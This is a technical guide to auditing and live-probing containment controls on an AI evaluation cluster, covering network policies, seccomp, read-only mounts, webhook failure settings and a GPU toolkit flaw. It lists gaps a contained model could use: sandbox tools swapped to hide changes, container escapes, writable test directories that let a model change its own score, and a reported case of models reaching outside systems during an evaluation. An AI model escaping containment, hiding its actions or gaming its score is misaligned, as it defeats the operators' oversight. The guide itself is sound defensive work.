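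Tests should also cover empty values. *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a vulnerability record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a fault in Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, which restricts a program's access to files and the network. Before version 0.0.16, the tool did not properly enforce its network restrictions if the policy listed no allowed domains. An operator who wanted to block all network access would naturally leave that list empty. The record rates the severity as low. A test that attempted one connection with an empty list would have caught the fault before release.

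In a build system, engineers can run tests that are too dangerous to run anywhere else, because they can discard the machines afterward. For example, they can delete a cluster's network policy to see what a running model does next, or try to deploy a hostile image that the cluster might accept. Neither test is safe on a production cluster.

### Removing the control to check the tests

A test suite can pass even if none of its tests depends on the control. Mutation testing checks for this by making a small change to the code and rerunning the tests. Each changed copy is called a mutant, which is killed if any test fails and survives if they all pass. For a security control, the first mutant to try is the code without the control. An engineer can delete the line that adds the network-policy label, or the rule that rejects foreign images, and run the suite in a few minutes.

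Open Policy Agent's introductory example shows why the suite needs both permitted and forbidden inputs. The policy has two rules that allow requests. Deleting one makes only one of the four tests fail, a test that expects permission. Both tests that expect a refusal still pass, because a policy that allows less still refuses those requests. Deleting a rule that refuses requests makes the policy allow more, so only a test that expects a refusal can detect the deletion. A policy in iximiuz Labs' training exercise *Gatekeeper* has no more effect than a deleted one. It is installed and set to refuse, but its rule reads a field that pods do not have, so it admits every image it should block.

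Researchers have long applied this method to access rules. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) describes tests that send requests to a policy and check whether each is permitted or denied as expected. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) lists mutants for such policies, including ones that turn a permission into a prohibition or the reverse.

Hill took a program that verifies evidence about AI agents' results and removed, one at a time, the 112 statements that could reject a bundle of evidence. In 75 cases, every test still passed, so the test suite protected only 37 of the statements. Fixing four faults that Hill had found by hand, and testing those fixes, left that number unchanged. Writing a test for each unprotected statement raised the total to 112 of 119. That rise is partly built into the method, since the new tests targeted those statements,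 and Hill measured only one program, his own. The lack of improvement after the four fixes is still a useful warning to teams that add a test only after each incident.

In Shaw's study, 86 of the 343 policy-engine mutants that loaded survived every test case. Some of these did not change the engine's behaviour, so their survival doesn't show a gap in the tests. Someone has to read the survivors to tell which ones matter.

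Mutation testing also can't detect a missing check. One of Hill's four forgeries succeeded because the program had no statement to reject it, so there was nothing to delete. The registry allowlist has a similar problem. A suite that tests only `myregistry.com/eval-runner:1.4` and `nginx` fails when someone removes the policy, so it kills that mutant, but the look-alike still gets in. A more useful mutant removes only the slash from the correct entry, `myregistry.com/`, and survives until the suite includes a look-alike. Engineers should therefore mutate the lists and settings that a policy reads, as well as its code.

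### Differences between the repository and the cluster

Even a thorough suite tests what is in the repository. The cluster can differ from it in several ways:

| Difference | How a tested control can still fail | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The cluster runs a launcher built before the fix | The tested build and the running build |
| Override | An engineer has edited the allowlist in the cluster | The tested file and the stored policy |
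| Policy engine | The deployed engine lacks a function that the policy calls | The engine's version and settings |
| Kernel | A node's kernel does not support a restriction that the build machine's kernel applied | The kernel versions |
| Network plugin | The plugin ignores policies that the test cluster enforced | The plugin, its version and its settings |
| Failure setting | The cluster admits every pod while the policy engine is down | The setting for an unavailable engine |

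The policy-engine row applies even when both engines read the same language. Newton's *Testing Policies & Oracles* warns that its product evaluates Rego with a different engine from OPA, so a passing `opa test` doesn't prove that every function in the policy is available in Newton's engine. The failure setting is easy to miss because it isn't part of the policy. According to Sidereal's *The Configuration-Effectiveness Gap*, the documentation of a tool that probes live controls, many production Kubernetes clusters are still configured to ignore a policy engine that doesn't respond. Operators often choose this setting so that an engine outage won't block their work, but it also means that an attacker who can crash the engine can start any pod that the policy would have refused.

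### Image digests and signed build records

Version differences are the easiest to rule out. An image's name usually ends in a tag such as `1.4`, but the registry's owner can move that tag to a different image. A digest is a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, so it changes whenever they do. If the build system records the digest of the image it tested, and the operator deploys by digest, an auditor can compare that record with the digest Kubernetes reports for each running container.

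Many tests run on the source code before an image exists, so the auditor also needs a link from the code to the image, which a signed build record provides. The build system records the source version it used and the digest of the image it produced, then signs the record so that others can detect changes. The auditor can then trace the test result to a source version, that version to a digest, and the digest to a running container. The build record doesn't show whether the tests passed, so the build system should also sign the test result, together with the source version or digest it applies to.

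Build records and the rules for checking them can also have gaps. Hill notes that SLSA, a specification for build records, does not require the list of an image's dependencies to be complete. The rules in in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of a build, allow any file they don't mention unless the operator adds a final rule forbidding all other files. The verifier can also be faulty. In 2022, cosign, a widely used program for checking signed records, could report success when the requested type of record was missing, as long as some other record had a valid signature. An engineer should therefore also test the verification step with inputs it should reject: an unsigned image, a valid record for a different image, and a valid record of the wrong type.

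A matching digest doesn't verify anything outside the image, such as the node's kernel, directories mounted from the host, or the network policy. Teams can use the same method for policies, because Gatekeeper's test tool can load them from a registry as a package, and the package has a digest just as an image does. The examples in the tool's documentation refer to the package by a tag, `v1`, so a team that copies them should replace the tag with the digest.

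Tests of the kernel, the plugin and the failure setting have to run on the deployed system. AICR's *gate* (2026), an NVIDIA tool, runs tests against a real cluster and reports success only after every component has passed continuously for a set time. But if those tests only check whether the components have started, a cluster whose network plugin ignores policies will pass.

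## How to test a control on the running system

A live probe can be as small as one connection attempt from an evaluation container to a server the testers own. The attempt takes seconds, and most of the work is establishing that the control, rather than something else, stopped it.

### A live probe, step by step

The testers first pick a sub-claim and write down which attempt must fail and what result would refute the sub-claim. For example, if the sub-claim is that the evaluation container cannot make direct connections, a packet from the container in the log of the testers' own server would refute it.

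The testers then run the probe from the position of the workload that the control confines. On the evaluation cluster, they ask the evaluation service to start a container in the usual way, so that it gets the same label, account and permissions as a container in which a model is working. A pod that an engineer starts by hand may lack the label that the network policy selects, and its probe will then connect even though a real evaluation pod's would be blocked. The pod may also land in a part of the cluster with a stricter policy, where its probe fails even though the real pods can still connect. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) similarly warns that a firewall between the testers and their target can block part of a test and hide a weakness.

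Tests run from inside the container may be unreliable, because the workload may have altered the tools there. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training environment in which groups of AI agents share administrator access to a sandbox. An agent could replace the sandbox's shell and search programs with versions that hide its changes. Checking the programs' fingerprints doesn't help, because the tools that compute them are in the same sandbox and could be altered too. The testers should therefore use a fresh container, run the probe before any model's code starts, and take the result from the log on their own server.

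Next, the testers do a comparison run, repeating the same probe from a place where the control is absent. They start a second pod with the same image on the same node, but without the label, so that the policy does not select it. If this pod's connection reaches their server, they know that the probe program works, the server is up and a route exists. If it doesn't, they have learned nothing about the policy, because something else is blocking both pods. They then have to find the other cause or repeat both runs in a test copy of the cluster where it is absent.

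The comparison pod is a deliberate gap in the defences, so it should hold no model or weights, and the testers should delete it within minutes. The probe also has to be harmless when no control stops it. *AgentBay* (2025) compares how a sandbox for AI agents and an ordinary Linux machine handle the same attacks. The sandbox contained them, but on the ordinary machine one attack caused irreversible instability and exposed the host's credentials. Testers who need a destructive probe should run the comparison on a disposable machine.

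Each of the five routes out of the evaluation containers needs its own probe and comparison:

| Route | Attempt from the evaluation pod | What the comparison run must show | How the probe could mislead without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connections | Contact the testers' server by TCP, UDP and ping | The server logs all three | The server is down, or the image has no `ping` program |
| Name lookup | Look up a name the testers have just invented in their own domain | Their name server logs the query | A mistake in the domain's records stops every query |
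| IPv6 | Contact the testers' server at its IPv6 address | The server logs the packet | The network carries no IPv6, so nothing exercises the policy |
| Shared internal services | Ask the package store for a file on the testers' server | A test store without the approved list fetches the file | The store is offline and would fetch nothing for anyone |
| Cloud metadata address | Ask the service for the machine's own name | The service answers | These machines have no metadata service |

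If the network carries no IPv6 traffic, the containers cannot use that route and the sub-claim holds for now. The testers should attribute this result to the network, not the policy, and repeat the probe if anyone turns IPv6 on.

### Ruling out other causes

The most common false pass probably comes from a missing program. Many container images leave out network tools to save space, so a script that calls `curl` may get "command not found". If the script counts every error as a block, it reports that the control works. The script should count only the error that the control produces as a block and treat any other error as unexplained.

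Some controls make it easy to tell that they blocked a probe. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how coding agents perform under strict security policies, and each restriction in its set-up returns its own error. A forbidden website returns the web error 403, a connection that tries to avoid the proxy is refused, and a write to a protected directory fails because the file system is read-only. Network policies can make it harder, because many plugins drop packets silently and the connection times out, exactly as it would if the server had crashed. In that case the testers can compare the plugin's count of dropped packets before and after the probe, or read its log if it keeps one.

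A probe can also appear to succeed without testing its target. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes a system that generates small attack programs to look for flaws in new code. Such a program may open a secret file itself, print the contents and report a leak. The system rejects programs that do this, and it records a result as "inconclusive" when it cannot trace an effect to the code under test. Its filters reject 11.39% of the generated probes. The rate for handwritten network probes may be quite different, but they also need an "inconclusive" result, because a script that can return only "blocked" or "open" will report its own failures as one or the other.

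Davidovich and colleagues run three kinds of probe before each agent starts. Direct probes attempt the forbidden action, adversarial probes attempt known ways around the restriction, and enablement probes check that permitted actions still succeed. On the evaluation cluster, an enablement probe would try to download an approved package. If the container can reach neither the package nor the testers' server, it may have no working network at all, so the failed connection to the server is only weak evidence that the policy works.

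### Coverage, records and clean-up

Probes are quick to run, so an operator can build them into every start-up. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a system for training coding agents in which each sandbox first tries to connect to three addresses where cloud metadata services answer. If any of them responds, the run stops. This catches a sandbox that starts without its network policy, unless no metadata service would have answered anyway, in which case the check passes with or without the policy. The check also covers only one of the five routes, so a policy that blocked only the metadata addresses would pass.

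A result from one platform doesn't transfer to another either. *RecreationWorld* (2026) presents test environments for agents that operate computers and phones. One configuration verifies that its network is sealed by probing public internet addresses. The Android release has no verified packet-level filter, so the paper doesn't claim hard network isolation for it. A result about isolation also doesn't settle other questions about a sandbox. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating sandboxes, separates isolation claims from other assurance claims, which need their own evidence. For example, a sealed network is no evidence that the sandbox records a model's actions accurately.

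Scarfone and colleagues recommend logging every test with the time, the tester, the tool, the command and the addresses of both machines. For a live probe, the expected result belongs in the log too, and the testers should enter it before they start. A record for one route might read:

> On 14 March at 10:02 UTC, the testers tried to open a TCP connection to port 443 on their server from an evaluation pod that the evaluation service had started on node 17. They expected the connection to time out in the pod and no packet to reach the server. The connection timed out, no packet arrived, and the plugin's drop count rose by 3. At 10:03, a comparison pod on the same node, running the same image, connected to the server, which logged the connection. At 10:04, the evaluation pod downloaded an approved package. The testers found the control satisfied for IPv4 TCP on port 443 on node 17.

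The finding is deliberately narrow. The testers should keep records of inconclusive attempts, because a reader who sees only the final clean run can't tell how many attempts came before it.

After the test, the testers delete both pods, revoke any credentials made for it, remove temporary firewall exceptions and check that the removal worked. Davidovich and colleagues verify that their probes' working files are gone before the agent begins. In AI evaluations, cleanup also matters because the model could learn from a leftover script which routes the testers check.

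### Testing an alarm

The network policy is a preventive control, which is meant to block an action. A detective control reports an action so that someone can respond, and a blocked connection doesn't show whether that reporting works. To test a detective control, testers need to cause an event that it should report and follow the report until it reaches a person.

Suppose the company wants an alert whenever an unexpected account reads the model weights. The testers can place a decoy file among the weights, with a random code in its name and nothing valuable inside, and open it from an account that has no reason to read the weights. They record when they opened the file, when the central log received the event, when a rule raised the alert, and when the engineer on duty replied with the code. The code lets them confirm that the engineer was responding to this event and not to another alert.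 If the reply comes late, the four times show which stage caused the delay.

The company has to set the time limit before the test, and the limit should depend on how fast the harm could happen. At one gigabyte a second, copying out a terabyte of weights takes under 17 minutes. An alert that reaches someone after half an hour would be too late to stop the copying, though it may help an investigation.

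Alarms also need a comparison run in which there is nothing to report. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look for flaws in mobile apps, includes a baseline in which nobody attacks, and none of its probes triggered in any of the 12 cases. The equivalent test for the weights alarm is to count alerts over a quiet period. An alarm that goes off every few minutes will seem to detect the decoy, but the engineer on duty has probably stopped reading its alerts.

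Whether to warn the staff depends on the purpose of the test. If they are warned, the test is fair to the software but doesn't show how people would normally respond. Scarfone and colleagues describe covert tests, in which senior management knows about the test and the technical staff don't. A trusted third party can act as a go-between for the two groups so that nobody launches a full response to a fake attack. Covert tests cost more and carry more risk. The testers should also check whether the monitoring software is set to ignore their machines. Scarfone and colleagues allow administrators to set such an exception where it suits the assessment's goals, but it would make a test of the alarm fail.

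### Stopping a service that the control depends on

Some controls depend on another service to make their decisions. For example, if the policy engine behind the registry allowlist stops, the cluster either refuses every new pod (failing closed) or admits every new pod (failing open), depending on its failure setting.

To find out whether the cluster fails open or closed, testers should stop the engine on a copy of the cluster, not in production. A production cluster that fails closed would be unable to start new containers, perhaps including the ones needed for repair, and one that fails open would have no allowlist during the test. With the engine running on the copy, the testers should submit an image from the company's registry and one from a look-alike registry, and confirm that the cluster admits only the company's. They should then stop the engine and submit both again. If the cluster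 refuses both, it fails closed; if it admits both, it fails open. They should repeat the test with an engine that is running but never replies, since a timeout may have a different setting from a refused connection.

The test includes restarting the engine. The engine checks pods when they start, so a pod with a look-alike image that started during the outage keeps running after the engine returns, unless something else checks for it.

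A control may also fall back on a weaker check. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that examines an AI agent's actions before they run. If one of its checks crashes or times out, the system blocks the action. But if its classifier, a small model trained to recognise dangerous actions, is missing at startup, the system runs on pattern-matching rules alone and logs a single warning. Testers who only crashed the classifier during a run would conclude that the system fails closed, so they also need to start the system without it.

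A test result from a copy of the production system applies to production only if both have the same failure setting, timeout and versions. A configuration audit can compare these directly.

### SandboxEval

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published example of a fixed set of probes for AI work. It contains 51 Python test cases for environments that run code written by language models, and each one imitates something malicious code might do. The researchers ran the suite on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems that their own institute develops. Dyff runs untrusted code in Kubernetes pods, under a network policy that denies everything except a few internal addresses.

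| What the tests attempt | Cases | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| Read details of the system | 10 | Seven succeeded, including reading environment variables; three failed (sensors, users, processes) |
| Explore directories | 6 | Succeeded |
| Read files' owners, permissions and attributes | 3 | Succeeded |
| Change files, their contents or their permissions | 17 | Code could write only in `/proc` and `/tmp` |
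| Communicate with the outside | 8 | All failed |
| Carry out dangerous operations, such as a shutdown | 7 | All failed |

The most useful finding was that the environment variables, the named values a program receives when it starts, included keys, network addresses and fingerprints. The team reviewed whether the container needed them. Most of the other successes were harmless because the information concerned only the container itself.

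The researchers also ran the outward communication tests on a research laptop, where every one succeeded. This shows that the test programs work, but not which of Dyff's controls stopped them, since a laptop differs from a Dyff pod in almost every respect. Running the same tests in a Dyff pod without the network policy would have been a better comparison.

A "Denied" result doesn't prove that the system blocks the action, for two reasons. The researchers gave a test that label if it produced a permission error or didn't return the expected result, so a missing library could count as a denial. They also replaced risky actions with safer ones, such as checking whether the code had permission to alter a file instead of altering it. They say these substitutes don't guarantee what the real action would do.

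SandboxEval's results are also measured from inside the sandbox, so a name lookup that returns no answer counts as denied even if the query reached an outside name server and carried data with it. None of the eight communication tests targets IPv6 or the cloud metadata address. A developer could start with SandboxEval to test the evaluation cluster, but would have to add those two probes and an outside server to record what arrives.

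### Adversarial testing

Fixed probes cover only what someone thought to try. *MobileCybench* acknowledges that when none of its probes triggers, it means only that the attack had no effect the current set covers. The same limit applies to the five routes.

In an adversarial test, the testers adapt to what they find instead of following a fixed list. Scarfone and colleagues describe penetration testing as a loop in which testers gather information, attempt an attack, and use any access they gain to gather more. Most such tests look for combinations of weaknesses, each perhaps minor, that together give more access than any one of them would, and a list of separate probes can't find these combinations. The test can also show how skilled an attacker would have to be to succeed, and whether the defenders notice the attack.

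A denylist names the commands that an AI agent may not run, but a fixed list can miss a lot. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports a study of 1,709 real denylists in which a language model proposed ways round each list and sandbox runs showed whether they worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the class of bypass. A test that tried only the listed commands could have found them all blocked, even on a fragile list.

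Models are also becoming capable of testing containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that capable models can exploit known container weaknesses, and Claude Mythos Preview has since saturated the paper's public benchmark. A developer can use such a model to search for gaps more cheaply than a team of people could, but must also assume that a model under evaluation could find the same gaps.

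Adversarial testing is expensive and always carries some risk. Scarfone and colleagues suggest that once a year may be enough, with cheaper scans in between. For a cluster that changes every week, it seems better to test after each major redesign and turn every successful attack into a fixed probe that runs nightly. A failed attack is limited evidence that a control works, because testers have perhaps two weeks and a real attacker can take as long as necessary.

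Testers need written authorisation before they start, in a document that Scarfone and colleagues call the rules of engagement. It lists the systems that testers may and may not touch, the permitted methods, the hours, the people to call, and what happens if the testers cause an incident or find a real intruder. If the cluster runs on someone else's network, the network's owner usually has to consent in writing too. The document can also set a stopping point. For example, on a cluster that holds model weights, the testers might stop once they can list the weights directory, without copying any files.

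A model that carries out the test needs the same limits, and the network has to enforce them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during evaluations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic has since changed its containment and its practices for outside evaluators, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Probing the live network before each such test takes little effort by comparison.

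### Disruption and disclosure

An operator who refuses all live tests will find out only during an attack whether a control works. Operators often resist testing production systems because any direct contact can cause an unexpected halt, but the risk varies enormously between methods. One name lookup adds almost nothing to a cluster's normal traffic, while a flood of requests or a stopped policy engine can halt work. Testers can run the small probes in production, on one node first and at a quiet hour, and run the dangerous tests on a copy of the system.

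Test results can also help an attacker. Scarfone and colleagues warn that details of a network's design, settings and weaknesses amount to a "blueprint and roadmap" for exploiting it. They recommend encrypting such records, storing them apart from everyday systems and giving access only to people who need it. This justifies restricting the full record, but not hiding that a test took place or that a control failed it. A developer can tell outside readers the claim it tested, the dates, the number of machines and the result, and withhold the commands and addresses until it has fixed the fault. An independent reviewer with access to the full record can confirm that the shorter account is fair.

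## Worked examples from container hardening

An audit, a code test and a live probe can produce different results for the same control. Five controls on the evaluation cluster show how this happens: the network policy, the limits on what containers may request from the kernel, a read-only file system, the policy engine's failure setting, and the software that connects containers to graphics processors (GPUs).

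### Network policies

The objective is to prevent evaluation pods from opening connections to machines outside the cluster. The setting is a network policy that selects those pods, names `Egress` (outgoing traffic) as a restricted type, and lists no permitted destinations.

A code test can check all of this in the policy file before anyone applies it. The type is the easiest part to get wrong. If a policy names no type and has no outgoing rules, Kubernetes restricts only incoming traffic. An engineer who leaves out the outgoing rules to block all outgoing traffic can therefore leave it all open.

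Audits often check only part of a control. One of the two CIS checks on network policies requires every namespace to have a policy. Trend Micro, a security company, has the auditor confirm this by listing the policies, so a policy on incoming traffic alone would pass. The other check requires the network plugin, which follows the Container Network Interface (CNI) standard, to support policies. Tenable's *5.3.1 Ensure that the CNI in use supports Network Policies* notes that Tenable's scanner, Nessus, has not performed that check. An audit can also fail a good configuration. Red Hat's support article *"Ensure that application Namespaces have Network Policies defined" check fails* describes clusters that fail the CIS check despite having correct policies.

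Flannel is a simple, popular plugin that carries traffic between Kubernetes pods. Its project page refers users who want network policies to other projects. *Flannel and NetworkPolicies* (zwindler, 2026) tests a policy on a Flannel cluster anyway. A client pod first fetched a page from a server pod in another namespace. Kubernetes then stored and listed a policy denying all incoming traffic to the server's namespace, but the client still got the page. The same request timed out after Cilium, a second plugin that enforces policies, was added.

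A network plugin's name isn't enough to tell whether a cluster enforces network policies. Datadog's *CNI plugin does not support network policies* describes a rule that reads deployment files and gives Flannel as an example of a plugin that cannot enforce policies. But zwindler later added in a correction that Flannel has an optional component that enforces them. Sidero Labs, the maker of Talos Linux, documents a setting that turns on enforcement in Flannel from Talos 1.13. Without the setting, the cluster stores policies but doesn't enforce them. Two Flannel clusters can therefore differ in whether they enforce policies, and a rule that checks only the plugin's name will be wrong about one of them.

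Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, EKS, had a similar gap for years. AWS announced on 29 August 2023, in *Amazon VPC CNI now supports Kubernetes NetworkPolicy enforcement*, that Amazon's own plugin could enforce network policies. Customers had previously needed other software to do this, so a policy on a cluster with only Amazon's plugin restricted nothing. The feature was off by default at launch, so an auditor who confirmed only that the plugin was recent enough could have passed a cluster that enforced no policies.

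Even with enforcement on, AWS's *Limit Pod traffic with Kubernetes network policies* and AWS's *Restrict Pod network traffic with Kubernetes network policies* describe several exceptions that matter for the evaluation cluster:

- EKS does not apply policies to standalone pods, meaning those that no other Kubernetes object, such as a Deployment, owns. If the launcher creates its evaluation pods directly, the policy won't cover them even if their labels are right.
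- Policies apply only to a pod's main network interface. Training pods that get a second interface for a fast network card may have an unrestricted route through it.
- On an IPv6 cluster, an optional feature lets pods reach outside IPv4 addresses through an extra interface, which the policies don't cover. A probe over IPv6 would fail while IPv4 remained open.
- In the standard mode, a new pod starts with all traffic allowed until the plugin has configured its rules. A strict mode starts with all traffic denied instead.

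The last exception affects when the probe should run. A script that waits half a minute before trying to connect will miss the open period, so the container should attempt the connection as its first action and keep retrying for perhaps a minute. The Kubernetes API doesn't show when a plugin has finished handling a new policy.

The live probe contacts the testers' server from a pod that the evaluation service starts. It should use the server's IP address, because a policy that denies all outgoing traffic also blocks DNS lookups, and a probe that uses a hostname may fail before it sends anything to the server. The outgoing test in AWS's *Amazon VPC CNI now supports Kubernetes Network Policies* is a DNS lookup, so its failure shows only that lookups are blocked. The probe should also test ping separately, because a deny-all policy in Kubernetes is guaranteed to block TCP, UDP and SCTP, but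 whether it blocks ping depends on the network plugin.

The comparison run uses a pod that the policy doesn't select, and it can expose faults in the plugin as well as in the probe. Kubernetes (2021) describes a test tool that found a bug in the OVN Kubernetes plugin. Certain policies caused the plugin to block traffic incorrectly, even after the testers had deleted every policy. Without a comparison run, a tester could have attributed the blocked traffic to a policy that no longer existed.

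Testing from a new pod can also make network filtering look more complete than it is. In zwindler's cluster, Cilium did not manage pods that had started before it was installed until someone restarted them. A new probe pod would have passed the test while those older pods remained unfiltered. On EKS, an auditor can look for such pods with an Amazon tool that lists the filtering programs loaded in each node's kernel, then run a probe from a few of the oldest pods.

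### Capabilities, no-new-privileges and seccomp

The objective is to limit code in an evaluation container, even code running as the administrator account `root`, to the kernel functions that ordinary programs need. This limit reduces the risk of an escape through a kernel bug. Kubernetes offers three settings for enforcing it.

Linux divides the administrator's powers into about 40 capabilities, such as `CAP_CHOWN`, which lets a process give a file to another user. In Kubernetes, an operator can drop all of them with `drop: ["ALL"]`. The setting `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` turns on the no-new-privileges flag, which stops a process from gaining powers by starting another program. For example, a program marked set-user-ID normally runs as its owner, often `root`, whoever starts it, but the kernel ignores the mark when the flag is on. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that programs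 make to the kernel. The setting `RuntimeDefault` selects the filter that comes with the container software.

Mirantis' *5. Kubernetes policies*, a vendor's table of benchmark results, lists "Warn" for all three CIS checks on capabilities, so an auditor has to read the pods' definitions. Each container has its own settings for capabilities and no-new-privileges, so a pod with a hardened main container can include a helper container with neither setting. A code test on the launcher should check every container in the request.

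The kernel shows what it applied in a file called `/proc/<pid>/status`, where `<pid>` is the number of the process. The values below are typical for containers running as `root` under containerd, a common program for running containers:

| Line | No hardening settings | All three settings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `CapEff` | `00000000a80425fb` | `0000000000000000` | Capabilities the process can use now |
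| `CapBnd` | `00000000a80425fb` | `0000000000000000` | Upper limit on what it can gain by starting another program |
| `NoNewPrivs` | `0` | `1` | Whether the flag is on |
| `Seccomp` | `0` | `2` | `0` means no filter, `2` means at least one |

Each capability is one bit of the hexadecimal number, and `a80425fb` stands for 14 of them. When the container runs as an ordinary user, `CapEff` is usually all zeros even if nobody dropped any capabilities, so an auditor who reads only that line can wrongly conclude that they were dropped. `CapBnd` still shows the 14 capabilities, which a set-user-ID program could regain if no-new-privileges is off.

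The `2` on the seccomp line confirms only that the kernel has a filter. A log-only filter, which engineers use during development, blocks nothing but still produces a `2`, so a probe is needed to show what the filter refuses. The auditor should read the status file from the host, for the process that runs the model's code, because a process can tighten its own limits after it starts and other processes in the container may have looser ones.

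Each setting has a harmless probe:

- For capabilities, a process running as `root` creates an empty file in `/tmp` and tries to give it to another user.
- For no-new-privileges, an ordinary user runs a small set-user-ID program that the testers have added to the image. It prints the user it is running as and exits.
- For seccomp, a process asks the kernel for the number of its own keyring, a store for keys. The default filters in Docker and containerd block this call.

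The capability and seccomp probes both fail with "Operation not permitted", so the error doesn't show which control blocked them. To find out, testers need a comparison pod for each setting, with only that setting relaxed. The comparison also helps them spot badly chosen probes. Ping used to be a common test for the capability `CAP_NET_RAW`, but current container software often lets ordinary users ping without it. Ping then works in both pods, and a tester who relied on ping alone would wrongly report that the operator had failed to drop the capability.

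The results are most likely to differ for seccomp. Docker applies its default filter unless someone turns it off, whereas Kubernetes applies none unless the pod or node is configured to use one. An integration test that starts the image with Docker on a build machine will find seccomp mode `2` (filtering) and a blocked call. On the cluster, the same image can run in mode `0` (no filtering), and the call succeeds.

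### A read-only root filesystem

A container's root filesystem holds the files from its image. Setting `readOnlyRootFilesystem: true` prevents code in the container from changing them. Programs still need somewhere to write temporary files and results, so operators mount separate writable directories.

Suppose a model must not be able to change any file that will affect a later task. Each evaluation pod has a temporary directory at `/tmp`, which Kubernetes deletes with the pod, and a package cache at `/cache`, which all tasks share to avoid downloading the same packages repeatedly. The root filesystem is read-only, so an audit of that setting correctly passes, but a model could still replace a package in `/cache` that the next task installs.

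A code test can catch this if it examines the mounts as well as the field. It would compare every mount in the launcher's request, including whether it is read-only, with a short approved list, and fail when someone adds a writable one. By default, `readOnly: true` on a mount doesn't cover another file system mounted inside that directory. Kubernetes has a separate setting, `recursiveReadOnly`, for this.

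The kernel lists a process's mounts in `/proc/<pid>/mountinfo`, including some that aren't in the pod's definition, such as the shared-memory directory `/dev/shm`. Each line has two sets of options, one for the mount and one for the underlying file system. A read-only root often has `ro` in the first set and `rw` in the second, so a script that searches the whole line for `rw` will raise a false alarm.

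For the live probe, the testers try to create a uniquely named empty file at each place in that list, as the user that runs the model's code. In the root filesystem, they should choose a directory that this user owns. The expected error is "Read-only file system". "Permission denied" would mean that file ownership blocked the write, which would happen with or without the control. The same write should succeed in the comparison pod, which has the setting off.

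For `/cache`, the testers leave the file in place, start a second evaluation pod and look for the file there. If the second pod has it, the objective has failed even though the setting works correctly. The fix is to make the cache read-only for evaluation pods and let a separate service fill it. The testers then delete their file and repeat the probe.

Evaluation developers should also check where the scoring program gets its tests. If it reads them from a directory the model can write to, the model can change its own score without modifying the root filesystem.

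### An admission webhook that allows requests when its service is down

An admission webhook is a call from the API server to a policy engine for approval of a new pod. On the evaluation cluster, the webhook enforces the registry allowlist, which is meant to stop any pod from running images from outside the allowed registries, even while the policy engine is down.

A webhook's `failurePolicy` can be `Fail` or `Ignore`. With `Ignore`, if the API server cannot reach the policy engine or gets no reply before the timeout (ten seconds by default), it allows the request without the engine's check. The current API defaults to `Fail`, but policy engines come with their own settings, and Gatekeeper's installation files have long used `Ignore`.

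An auditor can easily read the wrong object, because the allowlist is in a policy set to refuse violations, while `failurePolicy` is in a separate object, the webhook configuration. Kyverno generates that configuration and can create one entry set to `Fail` and another set to `Ignore`, so the auditor has to find out which entry handles the allowlist. The webhook configuration can also exempt whole namespaces. Operators usually exempt the engine's own namespace so that the engine can restart after a failure, and anyone who can create pods there can then bypass the allowlist.

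Tests of the policy's rules don't exercise `failurePolicy`, because they call the engine directly. A useful code test generates every object the installation will create and checks that the right entry sets `failurePolicy` to `Fail`. If Kyverno writes the entry after installation, the test has to run in a disposable cluster.

In production, testers can submit a look-alike image as a server-side dry run. The API server runs all its usual checks, including the webhook call, but stores nothing, so no pod starts. For comparison, testers can repeat the dry run in a test namespace that the policy exempts, where the API server should accept the image.

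A refusal is evidence that the allowlist works only if the error message contains "denied the request" and the name of the policy, which means the engine made a decision. "Failed calling webhook" means the engine did not answer and the setting is `Fail`.

While the engine is running, this probe gives the same result under `Fail` and `Ignore`. The policy audit, the rule tests and the production probe can therefore all pass on a cluster that admits any image when the engine is down. An auditor can find the fault only by reading the setting or by stopping the engine, which should be done on a copy of the cluster.

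The API server also provides evidence over time by counting the requests it admits because a webhook call failed, and it can mark each one in its audit log. If the count stayed at zero throughout March, no pod was admitted this way that month. The operator should collect the count regularly, because it resets to zero when the API server restarts.

A simple allowlist may not need an outside service. Since version 1.30, Kubernetes has had a stable feature, ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, that evaluates rules inside the API server. An operator who moves the allowlist there no longer depends on a separate engine, but has to test the rewritten rule from scratch.

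### GPU containers and incomplete fixes

AI developers often use the NVIDIA Container Toolkit to give containers access to GPUs. As a container starts, the toolkit uses privileges on the host to add devices and driver files to it. The security objective is to prevent code in a GPU container from reading or changing the host's files. The operator relies partly on the toolkit having no known flaws, and the usual evidence for that is its version number.

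In September 2024, NVIDIA fixed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in its Container Toolkit. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-0132*, a specially made container image could gain access to the host's file system on versions up to 1.16.1, and version 1.16.2 contained the fix. The flaw was a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which an attacker changes something after software checks it but before the software uses it. CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024), a government alert, told users to update immediately.

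Scanners added a check for CVE-2024-0132, but Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.16.2 Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2024) states that Nessus "has not tested for this issue" and relies only on the version number the software reports. A host with 1.16.2 therefore passed. Trend Micro researchers reviewed the fix that October and found it incomplete, according to *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*. Versions up to 1.17.3 were still open to attack in their default configuration.

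The remaining flaw got its own vulnerability number in February 2025. From October until then, a company could have installed the update, kept a passing scan result and still been exposed. The scanner reported the version correctly, but the version was not evidence that a malicious image could no longer reach the host.

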